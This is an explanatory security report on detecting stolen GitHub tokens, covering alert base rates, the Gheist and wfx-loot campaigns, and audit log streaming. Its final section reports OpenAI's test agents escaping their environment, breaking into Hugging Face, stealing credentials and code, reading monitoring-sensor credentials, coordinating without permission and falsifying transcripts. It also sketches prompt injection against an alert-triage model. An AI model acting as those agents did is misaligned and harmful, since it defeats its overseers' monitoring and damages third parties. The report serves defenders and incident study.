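New tools cause bursts of alerts. If the company gives 300 developers the same coding agent on a Monday, as many as 300 tokens may show the same new user agent. An analyst can group these alerts by user agent and treat them as one case, but should not dismiss them just because there are so many. In the stolen-token campaign that Datadog tracked in December 2025, dozens of accounts also appeared within minutes with the same client. The analyst would be able to distinguish a rollout from such a campaign by checking the company's rollout schedule and the networks involved.

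Datadog rules can exclude values listed in a reference table that the customer maintains. Harrow Freight could fill this table from its inventory of approved agents. The table should pair each agent's user-agent string with its token or network, because a thief can copy the string.

### An intruder who is there from the start

A first-seen rule treats whatever happens during its learning period as normal. Suppose a thief starts using Dana's token on 1 September and Harrow Freight switches on Datadog's rule on 5 September. By 12 September, the rule's baseline includes the thief's user agent, so it won't alert until the thief changes client. Elastic's rule uses a rolling window, so it will also alert if the thief returns after a pause of more than 14 days, but not if the thief returns every week.

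Harrow Freight can reduce this risk by searching its stored logs for intruders before it turns the rule on, as Priya did. It can also list every combination of token, user agent and network in those logs and ask the owners which ones they do not recognise. For important accounts, the company could replace the long-lived tokens just before learning begins, so that any stolen copies stop working.

The same risk returns whenever a rule relearns its baseline. In Datadog's similarity method, any change to the rule restarts the learning period, which is seven days by default. The rule raises no alerts while it learns, so a team that adjusts it every week would never receive alerts from it.

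### How many alerts would be real

The following figures are invented. Harrow Freight has 900 active tokens, and on an average day 2% of them show a user agent that is new for that token. If all of these have harmless causes, the rule produces 18 benign alerts a day. If nine in ten come from version updates, stripping version numbers from the user agents cuts the alerts to 1.8 a day.

Someone misuses a token once every 90 days, and the rule catches 90% of cases. The share of alerts that are real is:

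```
share = (m × d) / (m × d + b)
```

Here `m` is the number of misuses per day, `d` is the share of them the rule catches, and `b` is the number of benign alerts per day. If `m` is 1/90, `d` is 0.9 and `b` is 1.8, the rule produces 0.01 real alerts a day out of 1.81 in total. About 0.55% of its alerts are therefore real, or one for every 180 benign alerts.

Now suppose the rule fires only if the token also appears on a new ASN. This is true of 10% of the benign alerts and 80% of the real ones. Suppose it also requires a private clone, which accompanies 5% of the remaining benign alerts and 70% of the remaining real ones. Each condition multiplies the benign and real alerts by its own percentages:

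```
share = (1/90 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) / (1/90 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 1.8 × 0.1 × 0.05)
      = 0.0056 / 0.0146
      = 38%
```

The table gives average numbers of alerts over 90 days, during which one misuse takes place.

| Rule requires | Benign alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real | Misuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user agent, with version | 1,620 | 0.90 | 0.06% | 10% |
| New user agent, version stripped | 162 | 0.90 | 0.55% | 10% |
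| The same, plus a new ASN | 16.2 | 0.72 | 4% | 28% |
| The same, plus a private clone | 0.81 | 0.50 | 38% | 50% |

The strictest rule produces just over one alert in three months, but it misses half of all misuse. Requiring a new ASN excludes 18 of every 100 misuses, and requiring a clone excludes about 22 more. The clone condition also delays the alert until copying has begun, whereas a rule that needed only a new client and network might have alerted while the thief was still listing repositories.

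The table optimistically assumes that stripping versions loses no real alerts. If stripping versions reduced the share of misuse that the rule catches from 90% to 60%, about 0.37% of alerts would be real. That is still more than six times the share without stripping, but the company would miss four in ten misuses instead of one in ten.

The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent, so that among benign alerts, and among real ones, a new ASN makes a private clone neither more nor less likely. But benign changes often occur together. For example, a developer who sets up a new laptop in a hotel has a new client and a new network, and then clones several private repositories. If half of the benign alerts with a new client and network also involved a private clone, instead of 5%, only about 6% of the strictest rule's alerts would be real. The 38% figure is therefore optimistic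 until the company has checked how often these changes coincide in its own log.

### Combining signals without losing so many thefts

A rule can use the extra conditions to rank alerts instead of discarding any that fail a condition. The next table divides the 162 benign and 0.9 real alerts from the version-stripped rule into four groups, using the same invented percentages.

| What comes with the new user agent | Benign alerts in 90 days | Real alerts in 90 days | Share that are real |
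|---|---|---|---|
| New ASN and private clone | 0.81 | 0.504 | 38% |
| Private clone only | 7.29 | 0.126 | 1.7% |
| New ASN only | 15.39 | 0.216 | 1.4% |
| Neither | 138.51 | 0.054 | 0.04% |

Most of the benign alerts fall into the last group, which contains very little of the misuse. If Harrow Freight ignored that group and checked all the others, it would have about 24 alerts in 90 days, or one every four days, and still catch about 85% of misuse. At ten minutes an alert, checking them would take about four hours, compared with 27 hours for the rule without extra conditions. It would also catch about 34 more of every 100 misuses than the strictest rule. Alerts that meet both conditions could wake someone at night, and the others could wait until morning.

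Some published rules already combine signals. Datadog's *GitHub PAT impossible travel event correlated with new user agent observed* fires when, within two hours, the same token shows a new user agent and appears in two places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them. Another Datadog rule detects a personal access token used from a VPN that is not the company's, together with many actions across different repositories. Elastic's building-block rules can feed a rule named "Multiple Alerts from a GitHub Account", but classic tokens will contribute less to it because several of the building blocks omit them.

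Coding agents weaken the travel rule. Suppose Dana gives her token to an agent that runs in a data centre abroad while she works on her laptop. The log then shows a new user agent and impossible travel at the same time, but both have the same cause, so together they are little more evidence than either alone. The alert would be useful if her employer had banned such agents, but it would not be good evidence that her token was stolen.

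A team can also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research study, proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alerts, because acting on every alert wastes effort when intruders are rare. But waiting is risky when a token has been stolen. The thief who had Tom's token needed two minutes, and the one in Wiz's investigation finished the bulk cloning in less than six hours.

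### Research on base rates, and what vendors publish

The low share of real alerts illustrates the base-rate fallacy, which is judging an alarm by how well it detects a rare event while ignoring how rare the event is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. In an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) estimated that the false alarm rate would need to be around one in 100,000, under assumptions he considered reasonable.

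Harrow Freight's invented figures lead to a similar number. The rule checks each of 900 tokens once a day for 90 days, which makes 81,000 checks, and one of them coincides with misuse. If the rule catches 90% of misuse, then for half of its alerts to be real, it can raise only 0.9 false alarms in those 81,000 checks, or one in 90,000. The version-stripped rule is wrong about only 0.2% of harmless checks, but that is enough to produce its 162 benign alerts.

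The same arithmetic applies to rules that look for unusual volumes. Datadog's anomaly detection sets its threshold at roughly the 99th percentile of past counts, so about 1% of ordinary periods would exceed it. A company that checked 900 busy tokens every hour would get 216 harmless alerts a day before any further filtering. Real tokens are often idle, so the number should be lower, but a 99th-percentile threshold can still produce more alerts than a small team can read.

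*Recurrent Biases and Fallacies in Dataset-Driven Intrusion Detection Research* (Muhammad, 2026) reviewed studies from 2020 to 2024 and listed the base-rate fallacy among five recurring errors. Those studies used standard test datasets, such as NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017, which contain network traffic rather than code-hosting logs, so their accuracy figures are of little use for predicting how a rule would perform on GitHub's audit log.

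Neither Datadog nor Elastic gives a false-positive rate or a detection rate in its descriptions of these rules. Elastic comes closest with a "Noise" label, which its *Prebuilt rule components* defines as the number of alerts a rule typically produces. Elastic bases the label on data from all its customers' installations and warns that a rule may behave differently in any one of them. It rates the clone rule's noise as medium and that of the rule for unusual addresses as high. These labels help a team estimate its workload, but they don't measure accuracy, because even a rule that produces few alerts could produce only false ones.

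A company can measure a rule's false alarms by running it on stored logs and checking the alerts. Measuring missed thefts takes longer because real thefts are rare. With the invented figures, the strictest rule would produce an alert on a real theft only about once every six months. The security team can instead stage thefts with test tokens, using different clients, networks and speeds. If it stages 20 and the rule detects 18, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The result also applies only to thieves who behave like the testers.

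## The Gheist and wfx-loot campaigns, and what log streaming preserves

In the autumn of 2026, security companies reported two campaigns, Gheist and wfx-loot, whose operators used stolen GitHub tokens and then deleted much of the evidence. In both, the operators planted code that ran in GitHub Actions and gave them the passwords and keys available to that run. Both campaigns were clearly automated, but nobody has shown that an AI agent ran either, and an ordinary script could have done everything the researchers describe.

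Wiz tracked Gheist from 15 September and published its findings on 25 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. Some of the stolen tokens came from malware on their owners' computers, and others came from earlier attacks on software suppliers, such as the March attack on Trivy, a security scanner. In companies' GitHub organisations, the operators' tool switched between the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes. Help Net Security reports that the tool cloned private repositories before planting anything.

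The number of branches is a poor measure of how many secrets the operators obtained. Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, and every public Gheist run that Wiz examined was still on hold. The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition companies host themselves. Wiz saw the planted workflows run to completion there.

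The wfx-loot campaign began on 10 November. Aikido, the security company that named it, found that the operator had used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. The operator used these pull requests only to test whether a token could write to the repository, then added a malicious script to some of them. The table shows how the numbers fall at each step.

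| Step | Repositories | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Test pull request | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Malicious commit | 8,093 | SafeDep |
| Confirmed run of the script | About 1,970 | Aikido |

SafeDep, another security company, searched only the main branches of public projects, according to *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The number of confirmed runs, from Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*, also covers only public cases, so this number and SafeDep's count could both be too low. Help Net Security writes that the operator pushed the script into tens of thousands of repositories, but that figure better fits the number of test pull requests.

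### What the repositories still showed

The wfx-loot operator usually reversed the malicious change within a minute, then deleted the workflow run and its output. Some clean-ups took longer. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), also from iXBT, describes one malicious file present from 14:01 to 14:05 UTC. A developer who opened that repository at 15:00 would have seen nothing unusual in the current files.

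The history is more useful, because reversing a change normally adds a new commit and leaves the old one in place. SafeDep could still count thousands of malicious commits for this reason. In an up-to-date local copy, this command lists every commit since 10 November that touched a workflow or an npm settings file (npm installs JavaScript packages, and the operator sometimes attached the script to it):

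```
git log --all --full-history --since=2026-11-10 \
  -- .github/workflows "*package.json"
```

Without `--full-history`, Git may leave out a change that someone made and undid on a side branch before merging it. The command cannot find commits on a branch that the operator deleted before anyone copied it. SafeDep's search had a similar gap because the operator sometimes put a new workflow on a temporary branch.

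The test pull requests were easier to find, and 92% of them were still open when Aikido counted. Aikido infers that most owners had not noticed them. Many of the repositories may be old projects that nobody watches, so the figure is weaker evidence about companies' active code. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, warns that the account behind such a pull request is compromised even if nothing else happened.

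GitHub numbers each workflow's runs in order, so deleting a run can also leave a gap. If run 414 follows run 412, somebody deleted run 413. Slides from a 2025 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, list missing workflow runs among the signs an investigator can use. Developers also delete failed runs, so a gap is only a reason to check the audit log. Gheist probably left fewer gaps, because its tool planted a new workflow whose only run would have been number 1.

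Outside researchers also depend on what is still public. By 24 October, about two-thirds of the accounts in the Gheist campaign were no longer available on GitHub. Wiz thinks this was probably a response to its warning to GitHub. Closing the accounts protects other people but also removes public evidence that a victim might have wanted.

### What the audit log recorded

Gheist's clean-up left evidence in the audit log. Wiz found entries for workflow runs on branches whose names began with `ci-sync-`, followed by entries showing that a client with the user agent `gheist` had deleted those runs. According to Wiz's *Code to Cloud Attacks*, an attacker with a stolen token that has write access can delete workflow runs, their output, pull requests and branches. However, GitHub documents no way for a customer to delete an audit log entry.

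The audit log records that a workflow ran and that someone deleted the run, but it does not contain the text that the run printed, which is also called a log. Wiz says that companies rarely send this output to a SIEM, so they may have no copy after a deletion. According to GitHub's event list, the `workflows.prepared_workflow_job` event, which GitHub logs when a job starts, includes a list of the secrets that the job received. Even without the output, a company can use that list to help decide which secrets to replace first, though Wiz advises replacing every secret that an affected repository could use.

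The published accounts of wfx-loot do not include audit log entries. If GitHub logged the activity normally, a victim's log should contain a pull request, a push, a workflow run, a second push and a deletion, with most of these a minute or so apart. A company can search for the quick deletion without knowing any names the operator used. This query uses invented table and column names:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT d.repo, d.workflow_run_id, d.actor,
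       d.hashed_token, d.user_agent
FROM github_events c
JOIN github_events d ON d.workflow_run_id = c.workflow_run_id
WHERE c.action = 'workflows.completed_workflow_run'
  AND d.action = 'workflows.delete_workflow_run'
  AND d.event_time - c.event_time < INTERVAL '10 minutes';
```

The search returns runs that someone deleted within ten minutes of completion. Cleanup scripts normally wait days or weeks, so most of their deletions would not appear. An intruder could avoid the search by waiting more than ten minutes to delete a run, but the run would stay visible during that time.

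Searches that filter by token type could miss part of wfx-loot. According to StepSecurity, GitHub had issued some of the stolen tokens to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company, so that the app could act for its users. Datadog's three searches for private data and Elastic's rules for personal access tokens leave out this type.

One account's entries may also come from several intruders. On 18 October, 25 of the accounts in the Gheist campaign each created a repository called "Windows RDP Runner" within nine minutes. Wiz attributes these repositories to someone other than the Gheist operator. Aikido found a similar overlap between wfx-loot and GhostAction, an October campaign. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot operator had added the script to workflow files that GhostAction had planted, but Aikido thinks different people probably ran the two campaigns. Finding the `gheist` user agent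 on an account therefore doesn't show that the same intruder did everything else there.

### From a planted branch to a cloud role

Many workflows need access to a cloud service such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and they can get it without a stored password through OpenID Connect, a login standard. GitHub gives the workflow run a signed identity token whose subject normally names the repository and the branch. AWS checks the subject against the rules of a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. If the subject satisfies those rules, AWS issues temporary credentials and records the event in CloudTrail, its log of account activity.

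Suppose Priya, the analyst at Harrow Freight, reads about Gheist and searches CloudTrail on 31 October for `ci-sync-`, as Wiz recommends. She finds this entry, shortened here and with invented values:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-10-01T02:14:31Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "WebIdentityUser",
    "userName": "repo:harrow-freight/payments-server:ref:refs/heads/ci-sync-k3f9qz"
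  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/payments-test",
    "roleSessionName": "GitHubActions"
  }
}
```

The entry alone shows that GitHub Actions ran on a branch with a Gheist name. A company that had kept no GitHub logs could learn that much. Harrow Freight has streamed its audit log since spring, so Priya can take the repository and branch from `userName` and look for matching workflow runs. She finds two runs on the branch and the deletion of one of them. The deletion entry contains the hash of a token that belongs to Lena, a developer. Searching for the hash leads to a clone and a push, and searching for their IP address leads to a second token. Put in order, the events look like this:

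| Time on 1 October (UTC) | Log | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:11:40 | GitHub | A client clones `payments-server` with Lena's token |
| 02:12:05 | GitHub | A client at the same address clones three other repositories with the build account's token |
| 02:13:52 | GitHub | A client pushes to `payments-server` with Lena's token |
| 02:13:55 | GitHub | Two workflows start on `ci-sync-k3f9qz`: the planted one and Harrow Freight's own tests |
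| 02:14:20 | GitHub | The planted workflow finishes |
| 02:14:26 | GitHub | A client named `gheist` deletes its run with Lena's token |
| 02:14:31 | AWS | A workflow on `ci-sync-k3f9qz` takes on the role `payments-test` |
| 07:40:12 | AWS | Someone uses a long-lived key to list the contents of Secrets Manager |

The planted workflow had finished before AWS issued the temporary credentials, so Harrow Freight's own tests must have requested them. Wiz saw the same thing in real cases, where pushing the branch also started the victims' normal workflows, some of which assumed AWS roles. The CloudTrail entry therefore shows that workflows ran on the intruder's branch without approval, but not that the intruder obtained the role's credentials.

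Priya could tell the two workflows apart only by their timing, so she would have had to guess if they had overlapped. A company can avoid this by putting GitHub's run number into the role's session name, which here was just `GitHubActions`.

The last entry is harder to connect because whoever listed the contents of Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores passwords and keys, used a long-lived key instead of the role's temporary credentials. If `payments-server` had that key among its workflow secrets, the planted workflow is a likely source, but the key could also have been in the code that the intruder cloned. In the companies Wiz studied, someone also used the organisation's cloud credentials to list Secrets Manager hours after the GitHub activity, and Wiz does not say how they got those credentials.

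Searching for the branch name `ci-sync-` can miss jobs that use a deployment environment, which is a named target such as "production" with its own secrets. For these jobs, GitHub by default puts the environment's name in the subject instead of the branch, so Priya would have to match them by repository and time. One version of the Gheist tool could use environments, so this matters most for production passwords.

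If Harrow Freight had accepted only identity tokens issued for its main branch, AWS would have refused the request from `ci-sync-k3f9qz` and the role would not have been used. This would not have protected passwords stored in GitHub.

For wfx-loot, the cloud logs matter even more, because the script changed the victims' cloud accounts. It created long-lived AWS keys, altered a role so that any AWS account could use it, and added sign-in credentials to applications in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Azure credentials would let workflows in the compromised repository sign in even after the victim had replaced every token. GitHub's audit log doesn't record changes made inside AWS or Azure. In CloudTrail, an analyst can look for `CreateAccessKey` and `UpdateAssumeRolePolicy`, the AWS event names for the first two changes. In Azure, the added credentials had names beginning with `wfx-ci-`.

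Firewall logs would have helped only with the wfx-loot campaign, whose script sent its findings to outside servers or to the messaging service Telegram. The Gheist tool downloaded the workflow output through GitHub's own API, so the logs would have shown no unfamiliar destination.

### What a stream contains and who can delete it

Priya needed Git events that were 30 days old, but GitHub keeps them for only seven. Log streaming avoids this limit by sending a copy of each new event to storage that the customer controls. The stream includes audit events and Git events from every organisation in the enterprise. It can also include some API requests and, for enterprises in GitHub's preview, Copilot sessions.

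GitHub can stream audit logs to Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage, Azure, Datadog or Splunk as compressed JSON files. The documentation gives the file name pattern as `YYYY/MM/HH/MM`, which has no day and is probably a misprint, so anyone writing a script to fetch a particular date should check the actual names first.

The streamed copy should be out of reach of an intruder who breaks into GitHub. For Amazon S3, GitHub asks only for permission to write files, so an intruder who stole that permission could not use it to read or delete the log. They might be able to overwrite a file whose name they knew, unless the company had set S3 to keep earlier versions. An intruder who takes over an enterprise owner's account could still pause or delete the stream. GitHub logs these actions as `audit_log_streaming.update` and `audit_log_streaming.destroy`, and both deserve an alert.

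### Duplicates, pauses and late events

GitHub promises to deliver each event at least once, so it may resend an event if a network fault means it cannot confirm that the event arrived. Duplicates can distort any rule that counts events. For example, Elastic's rule for large numbers of clones fires at 25, so 13 clone events that are each delivered twice would count as 26 and trigger it.

Each event has an identifier in the field `_document_id`, and a query can count distinct identifiers instead of rows:

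```sql
SELECT actor, COUNT(DISTINCT document_id) AS clones
FROM github_events
WHERE action = 'git.clone'
GROUP BY actor;
```

Removing rows that share only a time, account and repository is riskier, because a program can start two real clones at almost the same time.

An administrator may pause a stream while working on the system that receives it. GitHub holds events for seven days, so a shorter pause loses no events. After a longer pause, the stream resumes from a week before the current time. After three weeks, GitHub discards everything it was holding. The table shows what would have happened if Harrow Freight had paused its stream on 28 September, three days before the theft.

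| Stream resumes on | Length of pause | First events delivered | Days of events missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | 5 days | 28 September | 0 |
| 10 October | 12 days | 3 October | 5 |
| 18 October | 20 days | 11 October | 13 |
| 19 October | 21 days | 19 October | 21 |

Records of the 1 October clones would be missing after any pause except the shortest. Harrow Freight could fill part of the gap from GitHub's own log, which keeps most events for 180 days, but by 10 October the Git events from the day of the theft would have expired there too.

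A stream can also break by accident, such as when someone changes a password. GitHub checks each stream every 24 hours and emails the enterprise's owners if it finds a faulty setup. They then have six days to fix it before events start to disappear. Owners who are executives and rarely open GitHub's messages could easily miss the email, so the company should make sure it reaches the security team.

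The daily check is too slow for Datadog, which accepts events only if they are less than 18 hours old. If the stream breaks at 09:05, just after a 09:00 check, the owners may not hear about it until 09:00 the next day. Even if they fix it at once, Datadog will reject everything from before 15:00 on the first day, so almost six hours of events will be lost. GitHub's warning about this limit concerns paused streams, but the limit presumably applies to broken ones too.

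Sending a second stream to ordinary cloud storage would preserve those events. GitHub offers multiple streams as a preview. Harrow Freight could also have a script clone a test repository every hour and raise an alert if the clone does not appear in the SIEM. This would test the whole route, including whether the SIEM can read the event, which GitHub cannot check.

### The same theft without a stream

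If Harrow Freight had not been streaming its audit log, Priya would have had much less evidence when she started on day 30. The Git events from 1 October expired on 8 October, but other audit log entries from that day last until 30 March 2027. The table compares what she could still find.

| Evidence from 1 October | GitHub's own log on 31 October | Stream that began in spring | Stream that begins on 31 October |
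|---|---|---|---|
| Clones and the push | Expired on 8 October | Kept | Absent |
| API requests | Never in the web view | Kept, if the setting was on and GitHub streams that kind | Absent |
| Workflow runs and the deletion | Available until 30 March 2027 | Kept | Absent |
| Text that the planted workflow printed | Deleted by the intruder | Never included | Absent |

She would still have the CloudTrail entry, since AWS lets customers look up such events for 90 days by default. From there she could find the workflow runs, the deletion and Lena's token. But the intruder used the build account's token only to clone, and those events would be gone. She would have no reason to suspect that token, and it would still work after Harrow Freight had revoked Lena's. She also couldn't tell which repositories the intruder had copied, so she would have to look for passwords to replace in every repository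 that Lena's token could read.

Turning on the stream after Priya found the theft would not help with this, because GitHub sends only events from then on, though it would record what the intruder did next. If she had discovered the theft on 5 October, she should have downloaded the Git events before doing anything slower, because she would have had only three days left to get them.

Streaming requires an enterprise account. GitHub suggests webhooks as an alternative for some purposes, and a smaller company could use them to record every push and workflow run. That would preserve the planted branch's name even after someone deleted the branch. GitHub has no webhook for clones, so the company would still not learn what a thief had copied.

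Storing the events need not be expensive. If Harrow Freight streams 50,000 events a day of 1.5 kilobytes each, a year of events comes to about 27 gigabytes before compression. SIEM companies often charge by the amount of data they take in, which can cost far more than cloud storage. A large company could keep all its events in cheap storage and send only selected ones to the SIEM, but it should then practise searching the stored files before it needs them.

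Log streaming does not raise an alarm by itself. Harrow Freight's stream recorded the theft on 1 October, but the entries sat in storage for 30 days until Priya read about Gheist and searched for them. An hourly search for quickly deleted workflow runs would have found the theft that night.

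## OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and code. Both companies confirm that AI agents were responsible, whereas nobody has shown that an AI agent ran Gheist or wfx-loot. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The published accounts explain how Hugging Face noticed the break-in much better than how anyone noticed the downloads.

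Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had entered its systems. It published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack.

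### Who noticed what, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. The table combines the two companies' accounts.

| Time (UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool reports a scan of internal machines; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | | Responders find an administrator-level break-in on a server that supplies software packages |
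| 8 July, 00:06 | | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A production server gives agents its credentials | |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | | A monitoring tool reports unusual API calls linked to the package server's roles |
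| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders begin to stop the test |
| 20 July | Says it has already replaced two credentials that OpenAI found | Links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | | Discloses its part publicly |

These times give the following delays, rounded where the accounts give only a date.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
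| Agents obtain production credentials | Agents download source code | 44 hours |
| Last recovered action | Hugging Face's disclosure | About 3 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI makes the link | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI makes the link | OpenAI's disclosure | 1 day |

In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", but did not give the time of its first alert. If "earlier this week" means Monday at the earliest, at least 43 hours passed between the first theft of production credentials and the response. The activity ended on Monday afternoon, but that doesn't reliably show when Hugging Face regained control, because some agents may have run out of time. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for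 reasons they could not establish.

OpenAI describes no alerts between 7 July, when it resumed its security tests after the earlier break-in, and 19 July. The 19 July alert was about agents breaking further into OpenAI's own network, and its staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials. OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Companies in this position can compare hashes instead of sending each other working credentials, but they first need a reason to contact each other.

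### What faster paging would fix

After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This implies a serious alert could previously wait longer, at least at weekends. The production credentials leaked on a Saturday, and by Monday the agents had moved through several clusters (groups of servers that work together).

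The main fault may have been how the alert was ranked, rather than slow paging. In a blog post about the 27 July timeline, the security company Anzenna writes that Hugging Face's tools combined several ambiguous signals into one coherent sign of attack, but then failed to raise its severity and never alerted the person on call. If that is right, a promise to act quickly on high-severity signals would not have helped by itself, because this signal was never rated high-severity. Hugging Face says it improved detection as well as alerting, which may include the ranking of alerts, but its disclosure gives no details.

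The agents found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories at 19:32 on Saturday and downloaded the code more than 29 hours later. Replacing the key on Sunday morning would probably have prevented the download, unless the agents could have stolen the new key from the same place.

OpenAI also lost time after its tools had worked. On 27 June, responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server to pass messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and closed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet just after midnight.

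On 19 July, the agents kept working while people investigated. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's password store, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Under those limits, staff would have stopped the agents by 13:03 on 19 July, well before the agents read the secrets.

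The new limits apply to alerts from a different monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the judgement itself and already knew what the monitor had to find.

A company can measure how long it takes to respond to signs of an attack by simulating them late on a Saturday, for example by cloning test repositories with a test token from a rented server, and recording when someone calls. This tests the alert ranking as well as the pager, whereas a message sent straight to the pager would skip the ranking.

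### A language model that sorts alerts

Hugging Face says it first noticed the intrusion through language-model triage. Its detectors report anomalies, and a language model reads the reports to separate likely attacks from everyday noise. The connection between several reports exposed the agents.

A fixed rule can also combine signals, but somebody has to choose the combination in advance. A language model can read alerts that nobody thought to connect and suggest that they belong to one attack. It can also use information that is hard to write into a rule. For example, if Dana's token appears with a new user agent and a ticket records that she received a new laptop that morning, the model could rank the alert low and cite the ticket.

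The benefit depends on how many benign alerts the model fails to dismiss and how many real ones it wrongly dismisses. In the earlier invented figures for Harrow Freight, a rule for new user agents produced 162 benign alerts and 0.9 real ones in 90 days. If a model dismissed 95% of the benign alerts and 10% of the real ones, analysts would receive 8.1 benign alerts and 0.81 real ones, and the real share would rise from 0.55% to about 9%. If the model dismissed half of the real alerts, the share would still rise to about 5%, so the increase would not reveal the missed thefts.

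Hugging Face's disclosure gives neither rate. One success at a company with unusual expertise in language models is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often such triage would miss an attack at Harrow Freight.

A language model that triages alerts is also vulnerable to prompt injection. An intruder could put an instruction in the user agent string to treat the request as approved maintenance, and the model might follow it. It is therefore safer to let the model rank alerts but not delete them, and to check a sample of those it ranks lowest.

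### Where the 17,600 recovered actions came from

Most of the detail about the intrusion comes from logs that the agents left outside Hugging Face. According to the summary of the 27 July timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had taken over another company's test server and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that server while it was trying to stop the intrusion.

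The roughly 17,600 recovered actions come from those logs. Hugging Face then matched them with its own records from its dataset-processing servers, API and pods (the units in which its programs run). The summary does not give the number of actions that also appeared in Hugging Face's own records.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

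| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

These add up to 17,613, the total given on Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The first two days account for 28% of that total. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had not obtained anything from a Hugging Face production server by then, so Hugging Face's logs probably contained little about that period.

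Few victims recover an intruder's own log. Harrow Freight had only its GitHub and AWS records, so it could list the requests that reached those services but not the commands a thief ran on another machine. An intruder's log also needs checking, because it may have been falsified. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, by making one command look like another. Those transcripts came from OpenAI, not from the test server, but they show why Hugging Face was sensible to compare the agents' log with records the agents did not write.

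Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which tests a command without carrying it out. On AWS, a permitted dry run returns an error code, so a search for successful requests would miss it. Failed requests can therefore be useful early evidence, as they were with Datadog's two `repo-dumper` accounts.

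Hugging Face gave the recovered log to its own analysis agents, which reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The analysis grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, or roughly three actions each.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models from outside providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. An analyst who works only with a code-hosting audit log may get fewer refusals, since the entries contain names, times and hashes, with hardly any attack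 code.

Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents on more than a thousand long transcripts, with about $400,000 of computing credit, and call them "often-unreliable". Hugging Face reports no error rate for its own analysis agents. Hugging Face inferred that OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters to a security team trying to predict which files an intruder is likely to look for next.

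### Elastic's list of rules for the same attack

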